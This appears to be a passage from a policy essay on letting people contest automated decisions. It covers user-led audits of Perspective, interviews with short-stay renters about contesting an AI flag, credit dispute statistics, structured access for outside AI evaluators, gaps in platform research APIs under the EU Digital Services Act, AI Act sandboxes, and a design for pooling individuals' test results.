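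In the audits described in Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), each person rated about 20 comments on a five-point scale. In about 30 seconds, the tool trained a model on these ratings to predict how that person would rate a much larger set. The person then chose a topic, looked at comments where the predicted ratings differed from Perspective's, and wrote a report for the developer. An audit of several topics took about half an hour.

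The participants found problems that experts had already documented, and others that had received little attention. Perspective often missed veiled forms of hate, for example, and penalised slurs that their original targets now use themselves. The participants sometimes disagreed. Some objected to a slur for people with an intellectual disability only when the writer meant it as an insult, while others objected to any use.

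This is good evidence that people without training can lead an audit if a tool handles the statistics. It applies less well to credit or hiring, because anyone can judge whether a comment is hateful, but nobody can tell from a stranger's loan file whether she will repay. Stanford HAI reports that Lam thinks the same method could work for a company's ratings of job applicants. It would show where an applicant's opinion of a CV differs from the employer's, which is a reason to ask questions but does not prove that the employer is wrong.

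### What people want when they contest a decision

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays, most of them in the Netherlands or Spain. Each read a fictional letter from their own city saying that the city had found their home to be an illegal holiday rental, that it used an AI system in such investigations, and that it might later demand up to €21,750. An information sheet listed the facts that had raised the home's risk score, such as its street code and whether the person who reported it was anonymous.

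All 21 wanted above all to know why the system had flagged them. They wanted to know which rule the city thought they had broken and what evidence it had, and the list did not tell them. "Tell me the things I have actually missed," one said. A test interface would not have told them either. An owner could change the street code to learn whether the neighbourhood had raised her score, but she would still have to convince the city that she had not rented out her home.

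The participants' knowledge of AI affected what they could use. Those who knew little were mostly uninterested in how the system worked, because they did not see how knowing this would help their case. Those who had worked on fairness in AI wanted to question how the developers had built the system. Many participants asked for an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge who could question the city for them and knew of similar cases.

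The affected people generally wanted to sort out their own cases first. Challenging the system itself seemed more realistic to them if they acted as a group, and some thought comparing cases could expose recurring errors. They also agreed that correcting the system's mistakes was not their responsibility, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take.

The participants were reacting to an imagined letter. The researchers borrowed the design of Amsterdam's system, which the city had not put into use by January 2024. Two thirds of the participants had medium or high knowledge of AI, and all had a home to rent out, so people with less money or confidence may need even more help.

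The Eticas Foundation objects that proposals for user audits shift most of the work onto individuals who may lack the technical knowledge to build a case. This objection is strongest when a system's owner or a regulator relies on individual testing in place of its own checks.

Queries also solve only one of a refused person's possible problems. Stewart lists five points at which a challenge can fail. The person may not know why she was refused, may have an explanation but no way to test it, may have evidence but nowhere to take it, may face a reviewer with no clear standards, or may win without getting the decision corrected. A test interface addresses the second problem by providing evidence, but an ombudsman or regulator has to address the other four.

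### How many people would ask?

Stewart's forecast of modest demand is based on American credit reports, which only about 4 per cent of consumers dispute each year. Official figures from the early 2010s give the same percentage, but it is not a percentage of people.

The chair of a U.S. Senate subcommittee said that the three national credit agencies held files on more than 200 million Americans. According to insideARM, a debt collection trade publication, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported that consumers contacted the agencies roughly 8 million times in 2011 and disputed 32 to 38 million items. Someone with the same mistake in all three files might have contacted each agency. If everyone did so, the contacts came from about 2.7 million people, or 1.3 per cent of consumers.

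The figure could also be much too low as a forecast. Most of the 200 million had no refusal to contest, whereas Stewart's scheme gives access only after an adverse decision. If one consumer in five were refused something in a year because of a credit report, eight million disputes would equal 20 per cent of the number refused, though some disputes come from people who simply checked their files. Demand may also have grown since 2011. Credit reporting complaints to the CFPB rose by 129 per cent in 2020, although complaining to the regulator is different from filing a dispute with a credit reporting agency.

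Mistakes can be common even when disputes are few, because people who expect a dispute to be confusing or futile may not file one. Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup Improving the Accuracy of Credit Reports* (2024) describes people who lost disputes despite sending documents, and others who found the process confusing. An Arkansas man told ProPublica that the credit agencies had wrongly deleted his mortgage history and refused to restore it, and that several lenders would not refinance his home or car as a result.

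The number of people who use the access depends partly on its design. A system owner that puts a link in the refusal letter and answers within a minute will attract more users than one that requires a written request and proof of identity by post. Regulators should count refusals, requests, completed tests and corrections separately, because a single take-up figure wouldn't show where people give up.

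### Structured access for chosen experts

Developers of large AI models have used a form of structured access, giving small numbers of outside experts deeper access while keeping control of the models. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager reviewed published research and interviewed researchers to learn what safety researchers need from such access. They found that insufficient access often limited the work, but that different kinds of research needed very different access.

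They therefore proposed that developers offer special research interfaces and give each project only the access it needs. The same principle suits a test interface. A borrower who was refused a loan needs to see how the model that judged her would score an altered version of her file, while an auditor who suspects that the lender has switched models needs logs and a copy of the old model.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say auditors of the most advanced AI companies should see much more, including the inside of models, training processes and governance records, and should be able to interview staff. They describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which is the most that current practice achieves, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues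 say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

They also want to protect auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor. An audit's conclusions would lapse if the system changed in a way that undermined them.

Two developers moved towards giving outside evaluators deeper access in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and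 ask them to delay publication.

These companies give no such access to the people their models help to judge. An evaluator inside OpenAI also could not tell a job applicant why an employer's software rejected her, because the employer chose the prompt and the cut-off. The arrangements show that a company can let critics see confidential systems without publishing them. But both companies volunteered and chose who got access. A lender that could choose its testers might exclude the people with the most reason to complain.

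### When the owner decides what researchers see

Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to let qualifying researchers use publicly accessible data to study risks such as harm to elections. The platforms mostly provide this data through research interfaces, which supply posts and information about those posts but do not let researchers rerun a feed with the user's details changed.

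Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, compared what users see with what the platforms' research APIs return. They ran a sock-puppet account on Instagram during the 2024 US election and another on TikTok during the 2025 German election. They recorded more than 4,000 posts recommended to these accounts, then looked for the same posts through the APIs. They could retrieve about 75 per cent of the TikTok posts and 50 per cent of the Instagram posts.

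Most of the Instagram gap arose because, for much of the study, Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers. That rule excluded 49 per cent of the posts the sock puppet saw. Meta lowered the minimum to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. Those limits would have excluded 11 and 2.5 per cent of the same posts, so the 50 per cent figure no longer describes Instagram. But it shows how much an owner can hide through its definition of one term, "publicly accessible".

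Posts that disappear leave gaps that are harder to close. By early March 2025, only 54 per cent of the political posts from TikTok were still online, compared with 79 per cent of the others. Some of the missing posts had been played more than a million times. Both companies also require researchers to delete their copies of posts that disappear, so the remaining data underrepresent what the platforms or their users removed.

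The interfaces also leave out much of the information attached to each post. For one Instagram post, Meta sent 236 items to the user's browser but only 100 to researchers. Judging by their names, some of the missing items record whether Meta had restricted the post's spread or attached a warning. Meta also limits researchers to 1,000 queries a week.

The study used two accounts set up to follow politics, so the gaps may differ for other subjects. Even so, it is a warning for anyone drafting a right to query. A lender told only to provide "reasonable test access" could leave out the field for missed payments or allow only one query a day. The rule needs to specify the inputs, outputs and model version, and how quickly the owner must answer.

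Bekavac and Mayer could measure the gaps only because they had also collected posts as ordinary users do, which may conflict with the platforms' research terms. Official access should therefore not replace outside testing. Enforcement also matters, and the European Commission has fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including failing to give researchers sufficient access. It has preliminarily found Meta and TikTok in breach of the same duty.

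### Could a regulatory sandbox host a trial?

Nobody yet knows how refused applicants would use a test interface on a real decision, but a supervised trial could show this. Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a firm tests a product under a regulator's supervision. The 2026 amendments moved the deadline for setting up these sandboxes from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027, four months before the postponed duties for high-risk systems begin.

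A firm applies to join a sandbox and agrees a plan with the authority, which gives it guidance and, at the end, a report on what the firm did and learned. If the firm follows the plan and the guidance in good faith, the authorities will not fine it for breaking the Act during the trial, though it still has to pay for any harm it causes. The sandbox is not a test interface for the people whom the system judges. They have no right to start a trial, and the exit report becomes public only if both the firm and the authority agree.

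Still, the Act leaves room for them to take part. It allows testing in real-world conditions inside a sandbox, and its preamble mentions civil society organisations among those an authority could involve. No sandbox appears to have let affected people query a system in this way. The main legal difficulty is that sandboxes are for systems that are not yet on the market or in use, so a lender could test a new scorecard in one but would have more trouble testing the scorecard it already uses.

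The lender could randomly divide volunteers who were refused loans into three groups. The first would get the usual notice of reasons, the second the notice and a counterfactual explanation, and the third the notice and a test interface. The authority would record how many people in each group got a mistake corrected, how long they and the lender's staff spent on it, and whether those who later got loans repaid them. Poorer repayment in the interface group would suggest gaming.

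Suppose 5 per cent of people who receive only a notice get a correction, and an interface would raise this to 10 per cent. The trial would then need about 430 people in each group, by the same formula as for acceptance rates. It would need many more if most people offered the interface never opened it. If only 4 per cent opened it, the share who get a correction could rise by at most four percentage points.

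### Individual tests and a shared pool

A combined design would let each person test her own case and let a trusted body look for patterns in the results. Parts of this already exist. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021) describes audits in which real users report what a platform shows them, by hand or through a browser extension. It also sees technical audits as a key part of regulators' inspections. *MonitrLLM* (2026) presents a tool that collects people's exchanges with language models, along with what they wanted and whether they got it, so that communities can investigate their own questions.

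For a lender, the process could work as follows:

1. The refusal letter gives the applicant her score, her recorded data and a link to the test interface.
2. She checks the recorded data for errors before she uses any queries, as Huang and Grote recommend.
3. She runs her queries, alone or with an adviser from a union, a charity or the trusted body.
4. If she agrees, the interface sends her queries and their results to the trusted body under a case number instead of her name.
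5. The body looks for similar results and runs its own paired tests on a random sample of files, including those of accepted applicants.
6. It sends any pattern to the regulator and tells the people whose cases fit it.

Suppose the lender refuses 30,000 people a year, 4 per cent of them use the interface, and half of those share their results. The body would receive 600 cases. If a fault affects 300 of the people refused, about six of them would be among those cases. Assuming each had found the fault in her own file, the body would have a 98 per cent chance of receiving at least two reports, enough to suggest that the fault was not a single clerical error. If the fault affects only 30 people, that chance falls to 12 per cent.

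So pooling would catch fairly common faults but usually miss rare ones. Higher take-up would help. If 20 per cent of refused people used the interface and half of them shared their results, the chance of at least two reports of the rare fault would rise to about 82 per cent.

Advice would be one of the larger running costs. If each of the lender's 1,200 testers needed an hour with an adviser, that would take up about three quarters of a full-time job. The body would also need a statistician, secure storage and someone to deal with the lender, but could share these among many lenders. The regulator would fund this through a levy on every automated decision, so that lenders could not choose or reward the people who check them.

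The body would become a single point of failure. A thief could take thousands of financial files, and the pooled answers would be enough to copy a simple scorecard. Someone with an unusual file could be identified even without a name, so the body should keep only the fields it needs and delete them after a fixed period. The body could also fail to act on a finding because it lacked staff or feared a lawsuit. This would do less harm if the body had to reply by a deadline to the people who shared their results, and if those people had the right to take their results elsewhere.

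If confident, educated applicants test more often, their problems will be overrepresented in the pool the body sees. A lender might also cite a lack of complaints from, say, migrants as evidence that it treats them well. The body's random tests guard against this because they don't depend on complaints, but they work only if the lender supplies a complete list of files to draw from. The body should check that list against the lender's reported totals and a sample of its letters.

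One person's interests can also conflict with the group's. A lender might offer the borrower her loan at once if she keeps her results to herself, while an advocate building a case for 300 people would want her to refuse. The decision should be hers, and she should have her results before anyone asks her to share them. But the regulator could forbid lenders to demand silence in exchange for a loan, so that she could take the loan and still report the fault.
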